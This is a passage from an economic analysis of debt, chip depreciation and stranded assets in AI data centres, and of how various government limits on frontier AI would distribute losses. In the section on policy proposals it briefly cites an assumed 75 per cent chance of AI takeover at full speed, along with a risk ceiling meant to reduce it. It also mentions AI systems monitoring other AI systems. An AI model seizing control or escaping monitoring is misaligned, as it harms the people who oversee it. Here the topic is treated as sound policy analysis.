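Epoch AI found that five project companies had borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for Anthropic's TPUs. Fluidstack, a neocloud, will rent the buildings and supply the space to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying, on terms that vary by site.

The developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75 per cent for one site, Lake Mariner. Fluidstack has taken a ten-year lease there, with two options to extend by five years. If Fluidstack misses its rent, Google can pay the arrears and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

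The lenders at Lake Mariner advanced the money before there was a building, and Google's backstop for each building takes effect only when Fluidstack's lease on it begins. If Anthropic gave up its plans during construction, the lenders would depend on TeraWulf, which has promised to fund completion of the site. If Anthropic gave them up after delivery, much of the loss would pass to Google. The risk during construction may partly explain why the loan costs two points more than the A2 tranche despite Google's backstop.

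If all five loans ran for ten years at Lake Mariner's rate, repaying them would take about $2.2 billion a year. Adding the chip payments brings the total to roughly $10.4 billion a year, or 22 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May. The chip lease ends after five years, when the building loans would have about half their term left. The buildings would then need newer chips or another use, so a long slowdown threatens the building lenders more than the chip lenders.

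Google could absorb the loss even if it had to cover the entire $15.2 billion, which is less than a tenth of Alphabet's planned investment for 2026. Google also sells the TPUs and has invested in Anthropic, and those interests probably influence its view of a slowdown more than the backstop does.

### Neoclouds and Meta's Hyperion

CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, pays much less interest on debt backed by customer contracts than on its ordinary bonds. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 96 per cent of CoreWeave's debt costs about 7 per cent, because most of the customers whose contracts support it have top credit ratings. The ordinary bonds, which have no such contracts behind them, yielded 9.675 per cent when issued in June and about 15 per cent by mid-October, according to *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*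 (EconoTimes, 2026). *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in late November banks were preparing another multibillion-dollar loan at about 7 per cent. That loan is backed by a contract with Meta, so the lenders are mainly judging whether Meta will pay.

CoreWeave's more serious weakness is that its leases outlast its customer contracts. It leases data centres for 15 years or more and rents out the capacity to Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others for shorter periods, according to Parekh (2026) in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*. It has $72 billion of liabilities and operates 51 data centres. If a slowdown led its customers to let their contracts lapse, CoreWeave would still owe the rent. Anthropic's SPV avoids this problem because its lease and loan are designed to fit each other. CoreWeave's ordinary bondholders have no backstop,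 so they and its shareholders would be among the first to lose money.

In October 2025 Meta announced that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl would own 80 per cent of a joint venture to build Hyperion, a very large campus in Louisiana, at a cost of about $27 billion, most of it borrowed. Meta kept 20 per cent and leases the campus back for an initial four years, with options to extend. It also gave a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years, so if Meta leaves and the campus has lost too much value, Meta must make a payment, up to a cap.

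*AI is more than a bubble; it's a data center debt bomb* (IEEE ComSoc, 2025) quotes the Wall Street Journal, which called this a "Frankenstein financing" that mixed private equity, project finance and investment-grade bonds. Meta had just issued $30 billion of bonds in its own name, roughly doubling its debt. In *How growing credit risk could pop the AI bubble* (Axios, 2025), the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky said that big technology companies were increasingly borrowing in ways that do not appear in their standard financial statements.

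Meta has the right to leave Hyperion after four years, far sooner than Anthropic can leave its cloud contracts, but the guarantee could make leaving expensive. The cost could be highest after a general slowdown, when the campus would be hard to let. Meta can afford this much better than a neocloud could. Morgan Stanley calculated that the four strongest cloud companies could issue $400 billion of bonds at 7 per cent and still earn 11.9 times their interest bill, according to Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site. For Oracle and SpaceX, $120 billion of new debt at 8.5 per cent would cut the ratio of earnings to interest from 4.0 to 1.8.

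### Debt overhang and gambling on growth

The run-or-close rule assumes that an owner bears the whole gain or loss from a decision, but an owner in debt often doesn't. Michael Jensen and William Meckling explained the consequence in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). Shareholders keep whatever remains after lenders are repaid, but they cannot lose more than they invested. When a company is close to failing, a risky plan can therefore be good for shareholders and bad for everyone else.

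Suppose a neocloud must repay 100 next year. It can accept a slowdown and run its existing machines, which is certain to leave it worth 95. Or it can expand, with a 40 per cent chance of being worth 140 and a 60 per cent chance of being worth 50. Expanding is the worse plan because it leaves the company worth only 86 on average. But if the company accepts the slowdown, the lenders take all 95 and the shareholders get nothing. If it expands, the shareholders have a 40 per cent chance of keeping 40, an average of 16, while the lenders' average falls from 95 to 70.

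If the same company owes only 50, accepting the slowdown leaves its shareholders 45, while expansion gives them a 40 per cent chance of 90, worth 36 on average, so they prefer the slowdown. The company has the same machines in both cases and may have spent the same amount on them, so the size of its debt determines whether its owners gamble.

Stewart Myers described a related problem, now called debt overhang, in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1977). A company with too much debt may refuse a good investment because its lenders would collect most of the benefit. Suppose the neocloud, which owes 100 and is worth 95, could raise its value by 12 by spending 10 to adapt its site to other customers. Its shareholders would have to put in the 10, but would have only 7 left after the company, now worth 107, repaid its lenders. They would refuse, although the work is worth more than it costs.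 Debt overhang could therefore make a slowdown more expensive, because the owners who most need new uses for their machines would be the least willing to pay for the change.

These arguments apply to only part of the industry. Anthropic has ample cash and OpenAI reports no debt, so neither is near the point where its shareholders have nothing left to lose. An SPV cannot gamble, because it exists only to own certain machines and collect rent on them. The arguments best fit neoclouds, which Morgan Stanley describes as almost entirely dependent on new debt to pay for their expansion.

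That dependence also restrains them, since they need money to gamble with. In November CoreWeave raised its forecast and reported that quarterly revenue had grown 168 per cent to $3.66 billion, but it ruled out new unsecured borrowing for the time being (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Managers willing to gamble at any interest rate would have kept borrowing, though at 15 per cent CoreWeave may have had no good offers. It could still expand with loans backed by its customers' contracts, which lenders approve one project at a time.

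### The credit squeeze of autumn 2026

Borrowing was easy in early summer. In June the developer Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of high-risk bonds to build a data centre for CoreWeave and paid 7 per cent, down from 10 per cent the previous November (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). Epoch AI concluded in its case study, published on 12 August, that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

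Global issuance of AI-related debt then fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Financial Times figures cited in Mills (2026), *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, confirmed that his bank was tightening credit. Firmus, an AI cloud provider backed by Nvidia, shelved a share sale that had sought a valuation above $30 billion.

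Oracle's New Mexico campus, Project Jupiter, ran into trouble first. Banks had lent about $18 billion to start building it for Stargate, the data centre programme led by OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, and planned to sell most of the debt to other investors. By September they were quoting the loans at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar and had to keep more of them than they wanted, according to 金融界's *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现* (2026), which drew on the Financial Times. At those prices the loans were worth $1.6 billion to $2.0 billion less than their face value.

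Oracle then gave notice of force majeure on the project, Salas (2026) reported on 25 September in *Oracle cites 'force majeure' on Project Jupiter seeking protection from loan debt*. A tenant can therefore try to escape its obligations even when no government has limited AI, and lenders have to allow for that. In early November an unnamed seller put $500 million of data centre loans on the market, one portion of which was linked to the same site, according to Ehsan (2026) in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million*.

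CoreWeave's bonds fell in price in October. Their yield rose above 15 per cent and briefly above 16 per cent, while the price of insurance against default implied a 63 per cent chance of default within five years. Such prices usually overstate the real chance, because investors also charge for bearing the risk. CoreWeave's chief executive called the moves irrational, and its shares recovered somewhat after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company.

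By November large borrowers had returned. Companies issued about $80 billion of AI-related debt in the month up to the 29th, more than in any other month of the year except June, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026). That brought the year's total to $599 billion, compared with $226 billion for all of 2025. Companies with investment-grade ratings did most of the borrowing, but CoreWeave's 2032 bond was still yielding more than 16 per cent on 6 November, according to Owen's *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (2026). Analysts at Goldman Sachs had said in October that investors were still providing capital but had become highly selective.

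### Does debt prevent a slowdown or cause one?

In August, Fortune (2026) quoted two warnings from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. The first was that if the largest cloud companies slowed their spending, many borrowers in the supply chain could struggle to service their debt. Those borrowers would have a strong reason to resist a slowdown. The second was that disappointing returns could make lenders pull back suddenly and turn the boom into a long investment bust. In that case, the debt would cause a slowdown that nobody had chosen.

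Some evidence suggests that finance is already holding back construction. Parekh, relaying the Financial Times, reports that at least 47 large data centre projects were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, and that analysts at Bernstein thought only about 35 per cent of the planned American pipeline was credible. SB Energy, a SoftBank company that needs $174 billion to deliver what it has promised its customers, mostly OpenAI, put its share sale on hold. But many of these sites would have been late even if lenders had not been nervous, because more than 1,000 American communities tried to restrict AI infrastructure during the year and utility regulators were refusing grid connections to projects that did not bring their own power.

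A credit squeeze is also a poor substitute for a deliberate slowdown. It affects data centres not yet built, while developers can keep training on the chips they already have. Under the run-or-close rule, debt gives an owner no reason to switch those chips off. Lenders also cut off the weakest borrowers first. The squeeze hurt neoclouds and Oracle much more than Google or Amazon, so the companies best able to train frontier models were also the best able to keep borrowing. The squeeze eased within about two months. If it had lasted for years, it might have slowed frontier developers too, since both Anthropic and OpenAI rely on suppliers who borrow.

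The Wall Street Journal reported in September that Anthropic had moved its planned share sale from October to November, partly because the heads of the largest AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, were calling for slower progress. This is good evidence that chief executives who need investors make it harder to raise money when they advocate restraint, although the delay here was some weeks and Amodei advocated restraint anyway.

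When lenders retreat, a later limit would also strand less investment. If a government had imposed one in September, when many lenders were refusing new projects, fewer creditors would have had money at risk than after November's $80 billion of new borrowing. Debt is therefore a larger obstacle when credit is easy, which is also when frontier AI is expanding fastest and the case for a limit may be most pressing.

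## How fast AI hardware loses value

The older a chip is, the less money its owner loses from a limit on frontier AI, because the chip has fewer years of income left. How quickly this loss shrinks depends on how long chips last. Engineers, accountants and investors give different estimates, partly because they define a chip's life differently.

### Physical, accounting and economic life

A chip's physical life ends when it fails. Its useful life is the number of years over which its owner spreads its cost in the accounts. Its economic life ends when it earns less than it costs to run, which makes switching it off the better choice under the run-or-close rule.

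Chips can fail within a few years. Ostrouchov and colleagues (2020) studied Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee with 18,688 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI work. The GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, though many of the replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could change the economy, bases its assumption that compute depreciates by 30 per cent a year on this failure rate. The figure therefore reflects breakdowns in a supercomputer from 2012 and does not account for the chips' market price.

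More recent chips can run for much longer. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe buying 128 second-hand V100s, a chip that Nvidia released in 2018, and running them for a year to serve language models. They tested the chips first, removed the weak ones and kept 10 per cent spare.

Economic life can be longer still, because a new machine rents for far more than it costs to run. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, put the cost of installing a rack of 72 Nvidia chips at about $4.5 million, including the land, building and cooling. Large cloud companies quote $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year to rent an equivalent rack, which costs about $0.2 million a year to run. The lower rent would take nearly ten years to fall to the running cost if it dropped by 30 per cent a year, and about five if it halved every year. Big customers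 usually pay less than the quoted price. Starting from half the lower rent, a 30 per cent annual decline would take about eight years to reach the running cost.

Owners tend to retire chips sooner than this, because an old chip takes up electricity and floor space that a newer one would use better. Cao and colleagues put the typical service life at around three years, about as long as the warranty. In their comparison, V100s used so much more energy than new hardware for the same work that they were cheaper overall only where electricity was cheap. But if a slowdown kept owners from installing better chips, they would lose this reason to retire old ones and could keep them running until the chips failed or rents collapsed.

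### Useful lives and Michael Burry's charge

The useful life of a server is an estimate by the company that owns it. Most large cloud companies lengthened theirs between 2022 and 2025:

| Company | Useful life of servers in 2025 | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | up to 6 years | Raised from 4 in July 2022 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | Raised from 4 in January 2023 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | Raised from 5 in January 2023 |
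| Oracle | 6 years | Raised from 5 in mid-2024 |
| Meta | 5.5 years | Raised from 5 in January 2025 |
| Amazon | 5 years for some servers, 6 for others | Cut from 6 for some in January 2025 |

In the same month, Amazon shortened its estimate of how long its hardware would remain useful and Meta lengthened its own. Amazon explained that AI had sped up the development of new technology. Meta's change reduced its depreciation charge for 2025 by about $2.9 billion. Companies that own similar machines can evidently disagree in good faith, which leaves managers room to choose an estimate that makes their results look better.

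If a chip costs $36,000, spreading that cost over six years instead of three cuts the yearly charge against profits from $12,000 to $6,000. The total charge is the same, but profits are $6,000 a year higher for the first three years and $6,000 a year lower for the next three. While a company is buying many more chips each year, it always has more young chips than old ones, so the longer period keeps raising its reported profit.

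In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, accused the cloud companies of inflating their profits by assuming longer useful lives for their hardware. In a post quoted in The Wealth Advisor's *‘Big Short’ Investor Michael Burry Accuses AI Hyperscalers Of Artificially Boosting Earnings*, he argued that useful lives should not be getting longer when Nvidia was bringing out new products every two or three years. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that it would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to Fortune (2025), he thought it would inflate profits by 26.9 per cent at Oracle and 20.8 per cent at Meta. Oracle declined to comment and Meta did not reply.

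"Fraud" is a strong word for an estimate that companies publish in their annual reports, where investors can see it and adjust for it. The amount, about $59 billion a year, is also modest beside the more than $700 billion that five cloud companies plan to invest in 2026. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, answered in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, accepts that old chips still work but argues that this proves neither that the accounting is right nor that the chips earn enough to justify buying them.

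The dispute matters for a slowdown because the rate at which chips lose value affects how much of a later write-down a limit on AI would have caused. If chips lose 30 per cent a year, a three-year-old chip is worth 34 per cent of its cost, while accounts that spread the cost over six years still show 50 per cent. A company that wrote off its chips after a new rule would report a loss, about a third of which had already happened. If the companies are right about useful lives, the loss caused by an early limit would be larger.

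### Resale and rental prices of older chips

Cao and colleagues collected second-hand prices from eBay for two Nvidia chips. The V100 cost $10,000 when it came out in May 2018 and $60 in March 2026, a fall of 99.4 per cent, or about 48 per cent a year on average. The A100 cost $12,000 in May 2020 and $1,900 in March 2026, a fall of 84.2 per cent, or about 27 per cent a year. Both prices fell slowly at first and then faster.

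On the curves that Cao and colleagues fitted to these prices, a five-year-old V100 sold for about 18 per cent of its launch price and a five-year-old A100 for about 42 per cent. Accounts that spread the cost over six years would value a five-year-old chip at 17 per cent of its cost, so the curves seem to support the cloud companies, but they measure age from a chip's release, and companies keep buying a model for years afterwards. A V100 bought two years after release would be only three years old in the accounts when its resale price reached 18 per cent, and would still be valued there at half its cost. The prices also come from a small market and from years when demand for AI chips was rising sharply.

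Nvidia's newer H100, released in 2022, has kept more of its value than a 30 per cent rate of depreciation would predict. A used one cost about $18,500 in March 2026, roughly 58 per cent of its 2024 list price. The market for used chips is growing. Compute Exchange opened a resale market for H100s and A100s in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026).

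Rents on older chips rose sharply during 2026, after a weak start. A report by the venture capital firm a16z, summarised in 华商网's *英伟达H200租赁价暴涨143%* (2026), found that rents for the H100 and the newer B200 fell by about 23 per cent in the first quarter, then rebounded in April and May. By October, rents were 111 per cent higher than in January for the B200 and 143 per cent higher for the H200, an improved H100. 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026) reported that H100 rents reached $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up 22 per cent in a month. Over the year to late November they rose by nearly 60 per cent, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), while Nvidia's shares lost almost half their value after an October high.

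The reported rent on a chip depends on how it is measured. In mid-October the H100's hourly price was $2.74 in an index of actual transactions and $3.53 in a survey of advertised prices, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Prices also depend heavily on the seller. *AquiLLM* (2026), a paper on AI tools for scientists, lists September prices of about $2 to $3.50 an hour at specialist clouds and about $7 at Microsoft and Amazon.

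At $2.74 an hour, an H100 in constant use brings in about $24,000 a year, more than the $18,500 a used one cost in March. The price was that low partly because the buyer also has to pay for a server, a network, electricity and space, and because rents were near their low in March. But a buyer who expected 2026 rents to last for several years would still pay much more than $18,500, so buyers probably expect rents to fall.

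Rents most likely rose because new chips are scarce. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in August that cloud companies were using all of its compute and that supply would stay tight until at least early 2028. Customers who cannot get new chips rent old ones. Some analysts quoted by 星島日報 also suspect that the credit squeeze contributed, since developers who cannot borrow do not build data centres, and existing ones then face less competition. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may also make demand steadier. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that they keep older chips useful because they do similar work to closed models for about a fifth of the price. Ornn sells price data to compute traders, so it has some interest in an active market for old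 chips.

Duprey expects that Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, could ease the shortage and weaken demand for older chips. A general limit on training could have the same effect. Until the shortage eases, higher rents increase what an owner would lose by shutting down, so the owner of a four-year-old H100 had more reason to resist a closure order in November 2026 than in March.

### What 30 per cent a year implies

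The 30 per cent rate has a second basis that doesn't depend on breakdowns. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a paper on the cost of AI-generated content, fitted a trend to Epoch AI's data on chip prices and found that the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30 per cent a year, or about 41 per cent at the lowest precision each chip supports. A buyer has no reason to pay more for an old chip than for the same computing on a new one, so when new chips are easy to buy, an old chip should lose value about as fast as the price of computing falls.

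The table compares these rates with the accounts, the resale prices and a coal plant that its owner depreciates evenly over 40 years.

| Share of original value left after | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips losing 30 per cent a year | 70% | 49% | 34% | 24% | 17% |
| Chips losing 41 per cent a year | 59% | 35% | 21% | 12% | 7% |
| Chips in six-year accounts | 83% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 17% |
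| V100 resale price | – | – | – | 37% | 18% |
| A100 resale price | – | – | – | 73% | 42% |
| Coal plant in 40-year accounts | 97.5% | 95% | 92.5% | 90% | 87.5% |

If a company bought $100 billion of chips and then stopped buying, its chips would be worth $34 billion after three years, assuming they lost 30 per cent of their value each year. A $100 billion coal fleet would still be worth $92.5 billion by then. Waiting a decade to close coal plants would do little to weaken their owners' objections, whereas a three-year pause in buying chips would remove about two-thirds of the value that chip owners were trying to protect.

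This works only if companies stop buying. Suppose that spending doubles every year and that this year's purchases cost 100. Last year's cost 50 and are now worth 35, those of the year before cost 25 and are worth about 12, and so on. The whole stock is worth about 154, of which 100, or 65 per cent, is under a year old. In general, if spending grows at a rate g and value falls at a rate d,

share of value under a year old = 1 − (1 − d) / (1 + g)

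With no growth the share is 30 per cent, and with growth of 50 per cent a year it is 53 per cent.

While spending keeps doubling, the value of the chip stock doubles too, however fast each chip depreciates. If a limit came a year later, the stock would be worth 308 instead of 154. If all buying then stopped, its value would take almost two years to fall back to 154. Rapid depreciation is therefore a better argument for acting early than for waiting. A limit on training alone might not start the decline, because companies could keep buying chips to serve customers.

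AI models lose value faster than the chips that run them. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) measures how quickly customers abandon each version of a model. Developers announce a version's retirement after a median of eleven months, when it has a fortieth of its peak share of use, and switch it off after sixteen. If a developer stops improving its model, the model loses value as fast as rivals advance. If a limit slowed all developers at once, existing models would probably keep their value for longer, which would offset some of the developers' losses.

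### Buildings, grid connections and power plants

The other parts of a data centre last much longer than the chips. Amazon spreads the cost of its buildings over 40 years. Substations and transmission lines can last even longer, and gas-fired power plants, which developers have begun to build for their own data centres, commonly run for 30 years or more.

Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that installing a server rack costs $4.5 million, about two-thirds of which is for the rack itself. The other $1.5 million or so pays for land, building, power and cooling. GATE assumes that ordinary capital, such as buildings and machinery, loses 6.5 per cent of its value a year. At that rate, the $1.5 million is worth about $1.2 million after three years and $1.0 million after six. The $3 million rack, losing about 30 per cent a year, is worth about $1.0 million after three years and $0.35 million after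 six. If construction stopped, most of the remaining value would therefore soon be in sites and power equipment. Their owners would have reason to want a limit lifted for longer than owners of racks would, unless they could find other tenants.

Climate researchers use the term "committed emissions" for the carbon dioxide that existing plants, vehicles and buildings will release if they run for a normal lifetime. In *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (2019), Dan Tong and colleagues estimated these emissions at about 658 billion tonnes, more than half of it from power stations. They listed the world's fossil-fuel equipment by age and assumed that power plants would last about 40 years, as they have in the past. Plants that companies were planning or building would add about 188 billion tonnes. For a reasonable chance of keeping warming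 to 1.5 °C, the world could emit only 420 to 580 billion tonnes more, so owners would have to retire some existing equipment early even if nobody built another plant.

The 658 billion tonnes is a projection from assumed lifetimes, and it would be considerably lower if plants closed sooner. Nothing physically prevents an owner from closing a plant after 25 years. A similar 2010 study by Steven Davis and colleagues found 496 billion tonnes. The two studies differ somewhat in method, but much of the increase came from new construction between them. By the time of the later study, coal plants in China were on average only about 11 years old because the country had built them so quickly, and the stock of chips is now young for the same reason.

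The same method gives a much shorter commitment for chips. If each chip runs for six years and purchases have doubled every year, the existing stock would still supply about four and a half years of computing at today's rate. A power system whose plants were evenly spread in age between 0 and 40 years would supply 20 years of electricity at today's rate. Climate policy therefore has to deal with existing plants as well as new ones, while chip policy could rely mainly on controlling new purchases. But four and a half years of computing is enough to train many generations of models, so slowing AI soon would still require restricting what companies do with the chips they have.

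### Gartner's forecast of write-downs

Many of these assets may lose value even if no government acts. The research firm Gartner (2026) forecast in October that more than $3.5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure could be exposed to impairment by the end of 2030 if companies kept investing at their current pace. Gartner expects them to spend nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and another $6 trillion between 2027 and 2030.

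Gartner reached its figure by comparing the revenue that data centre owners need with the revenue it expects them to get. To cover their announced investment and financing costs and earn a 12 per cent return, they would need $8.5 trillion by the end of 2030. Gartner expects at most $3.6 trillion from businesses and consumers, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion. It does not expect the owners to earn the 12 per cent return before the end of 2032 (Hong 2026, *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*). The neoclouds look weakest because they have no other business to support them. Gartner predicts that more than 80 per cent of them will stop operating independently by 2030 (Gibson 2026, *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*).

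Saying that equipment is "exposed to impairment" is a much weaker claim than saying its value is lost. Under American rules, a company writes equipment down only if the total cash it expects from using and eventually selling it, with no discount for time, is less than the book value. The company must then cut the book value to what a buyer would pay. Suppose a group of chips has a book value of $20 million, would sell for $12 million and is expected to bring in $21 million over its remaining life. The company writes off nothing, although its return will be far below 12 per cent. If the expected income falls to $19 million, it must write off $8 million. A limit on frontier AI that slightly reduced expected income could therefore trigger large write-downs, even though most of the loss would have happened before the limit.

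The forecast also depends on revenue that is very hard to predict. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew more than sevenfold between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. If the industry grew at anything like that pace for another two years, $3.6 trillion would probably be too low. Gartner also seems to compare almost all spending up to 2030 with revenue up to 2030, although machines bought in 2029 or 2030 would earn most of their income later. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that a data centre repays its cost in about a year if it is fully used and rented at current prices, which reflect a shortage. The lenders behind Anthropic's chip lease are allowing five years.

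If Gartner is roughly right, owners who blamed a slowdown for their losses would be claiming for money they would have lost anyway. A limit might even save them money, because about $6 trillion of the $7.5 trillion that Gartner expects companies to invest between 2025 and 2030 was still unspent in October 2026. None of the unspent money is sunk, except what companies have already promised under long contracts.

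## What each kind of slowdown would strand

A government could slow frontier AI by restricting what developers do with their chips, limiting the size of training runs, or stopping companies from building data centres and making chips. The cost would fall on different people in each case. Limits on training would mainly hurt developers and the companies that hope to sell them more chips, while limits on building would make existing chips and data centres more valuable.

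### Equipment and expectations

A limit strands equipment if a machine or building that someone has already paid for earns less than it would have without the limit. It strands expectations if investors were counting on profits from growth that will no longer happen. Share prices fall in both cases, but only stranded equipment is a loss on money already spent on AI capacity.

Anthropic's value rests almost entirely on expected future revenue, because the company owns very little equipment. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that it spent only $482 million on capital investment in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.3 billion. Investors had valued it at $965 billion. PitchBook calculated that justifying this valuation would require revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to almost seven times the rate in the third quarter of 2026. If value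 moved in proportion to that revenue, a limit that held 2030 revenue to $200 billion would cut the company's value by $400 billion to $540 billion without leaving any chips idle.

Investors who paid that price spent real money, but Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Very little of the money has therefore gone into anything that a limit could strand. That may change, because Tully reports that Anthropic has begun buying some chips itself and installing them in data centres that other companies run.

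### Rules on how developers use their compute

A week after the employees' statement on pacing, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, proposed four ways to limit American developers in *How to pace the US frontier*. The paper recommends starting with the simplest and moving on to rules that would work better but take longer to prepare.

The simplest slowdown is a temporary pause. Developers could use their compute only to serve outside customers, which the group calls an external-inference minimum of 100 per cent, and would have to leave any other chips idle. If a developer now uses half its compute for customers and half for research, the pause would double what it has for customers, so its income would rise if prices fell by less than half. Prices could easily fall further, since every developer would be looking for extra customers at once. The chips would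 still earn something, but the developer would owe its suppliers the same rent and lose the profits it expected from its next model.

A second proposal would require developers to use at least 70 per cent of their compute for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. They would have to publish the code and results of the safety work, with a few exceptions, so a company that secretly used this compute to improve its models would share the benefit with its competitors. The safety share is a cost to developers because it brings in neither revenue nor a private advantage. A quarter of the $70.7 billion that Anthropic must pay in the twelve months to September 2027 would be about $17.7 billion, less whatever it already spends on safety research. The AI Futures Project suggests starting the safety share at about 5 per cent, which would be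 $3.5 billion.

Alternatively, the government could let developers use AI for their research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. Almost all the hardware would stay in use. Some of it might last longer, since developers would have to keep running older models they would otherwise soon retire. The loss would fall on investors who expect AI to speed up its own development. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that such a speedup is the core of the company's business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company with the same chips but no such plan would lose much less.

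The last option is a limit on risk. Outside assessors with full access to each company would estimate its chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below the limit. The AI Futures Project arrives at a limit of roughly 1 per cent a month for each of three companies. It assumes for illustration that AI would have a 75 per cent chance of taking over if development went at full speed, and that this limit could cut the chance to about 40 per cent.

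Two companies with identical machines could face very different restrictions under such a ceiling, and lenders could not know in advance which would be allowed to keep training. But the ceiling could also benefit chipmakers by increasing demand for chips, because it would reward companies for adopting safer methods, even if these needed ten times as much compute, and for running more AI systems to monitor the others.

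All four proposals assume inspectors who can check how companies use their compute. The group thinks that if governments agreed an international limit before they had built an inspection system, each country might have to switch off most of its chips for a time. This would be the closest equivalent to closing a coal plant, because the chips would earn nothing.

### Limits on training runs and capability growth

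A government could also cap the number of calculations used to train a model. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "pause button" based on such thresholds, enforced partly through the chips themselves. Regulators often use 10²⁵ operations as a first threshold for closer scrutiny. If an H100 performs about 400 trillion operations a second during training, reaching that total takes 6.9 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would finish in under three days. At October's price of $2.74 per chip-hour, the work would cost about $19 million, less than Anthropic will pay SpaceX for a single day.

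A hard cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would rule out the training runs that the biggest clusters were built for. The chips could still serve customers, but the fast networks that join tens of thousands of them would be worth far less. A cap well above the largest run so far would strand no equipment at first, but owners couldn't rely on it staying there. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap.

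Some members of the US Congress would instead limit how fast capabilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, which would let the government require such limits. A developer could keep every chip busy and still comply, as long as its models did not improve too quickly. The loss would mostly be of expected returns, and its size would depend on the speed the government chose. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Chips that lose 30 per cent of their value a year would lose 41 per cent in that time, so the limit would cost the owners of today's machines much less than an immediate one.

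### Stopping new data centres or new chips

A ban on new data centres would hurt people with money in unfinished ones, such as the lenders at Lake Mariner. AI developers would lose room to grow, but they would probably not have to pay for capacity that their suppliers could no longer deliver.

Chipmakers would still sell replacements, since owners would want better chips in their existing buildings. In the earlier example, spending doubles every year and this year's purchases of 100 bring the stock to 154. Replacing worn-out or outdated chips would take about 46 a year, so sales would fall by more than half instead of doubling.

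A quota on chip production, which Al Ramiah and colleagues also list, would cost chipmakers more, because it would also cut the supply of replacement chips. Bank of America expected the five largest cloud companies to invest $795 billion in 2026 and nearly $1.08 trillion in 2027, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026). Much of that goes to chip companies, which have planned around it. But only their factories and the orders they have placed with their own suppliers are sunk, and the rest of their loss would be sales they hoped to make.

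Either restriction on supply could make installed chips more valuable. Suppose a chip earns $20,000 above its running costs this year and will last five years. If better chips keep arriving and those earnings fall by 30 per cent a year, it earns about $55,000 over the five years. If a quota keeps chips scarce and annual earnings stay the same, it earns $100,000. If a ban on training puts so many chips on the rental market that annual earnings halve at once and then fall by 30 per cent a year, it earns about $28,000. The chip could therefore gain or lose tens of thousands of dollars in value depending on how a government slowed AI.

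The table shows the likely direction of each effect, inferred from the reasoning above because no government has tried any of these limits.

| Limit | Installed chips | Buildings | Lenders' claims | Developers' shares | Chipmakers' orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute to customers | Fall | Little change | Weaken if it lasts | Fall sharply | Fall |
| 70% to customers, 25% to safety | Fall slightly | Little change | Little change | Fall | Fall slightly |
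| Only older models in AI research | Little change | Little change | Little change | Fall if priced for self-improvement | Little change |
| Risk ceiling | Varies by company | Little change | Harder to price | Varies by company | Could rise |
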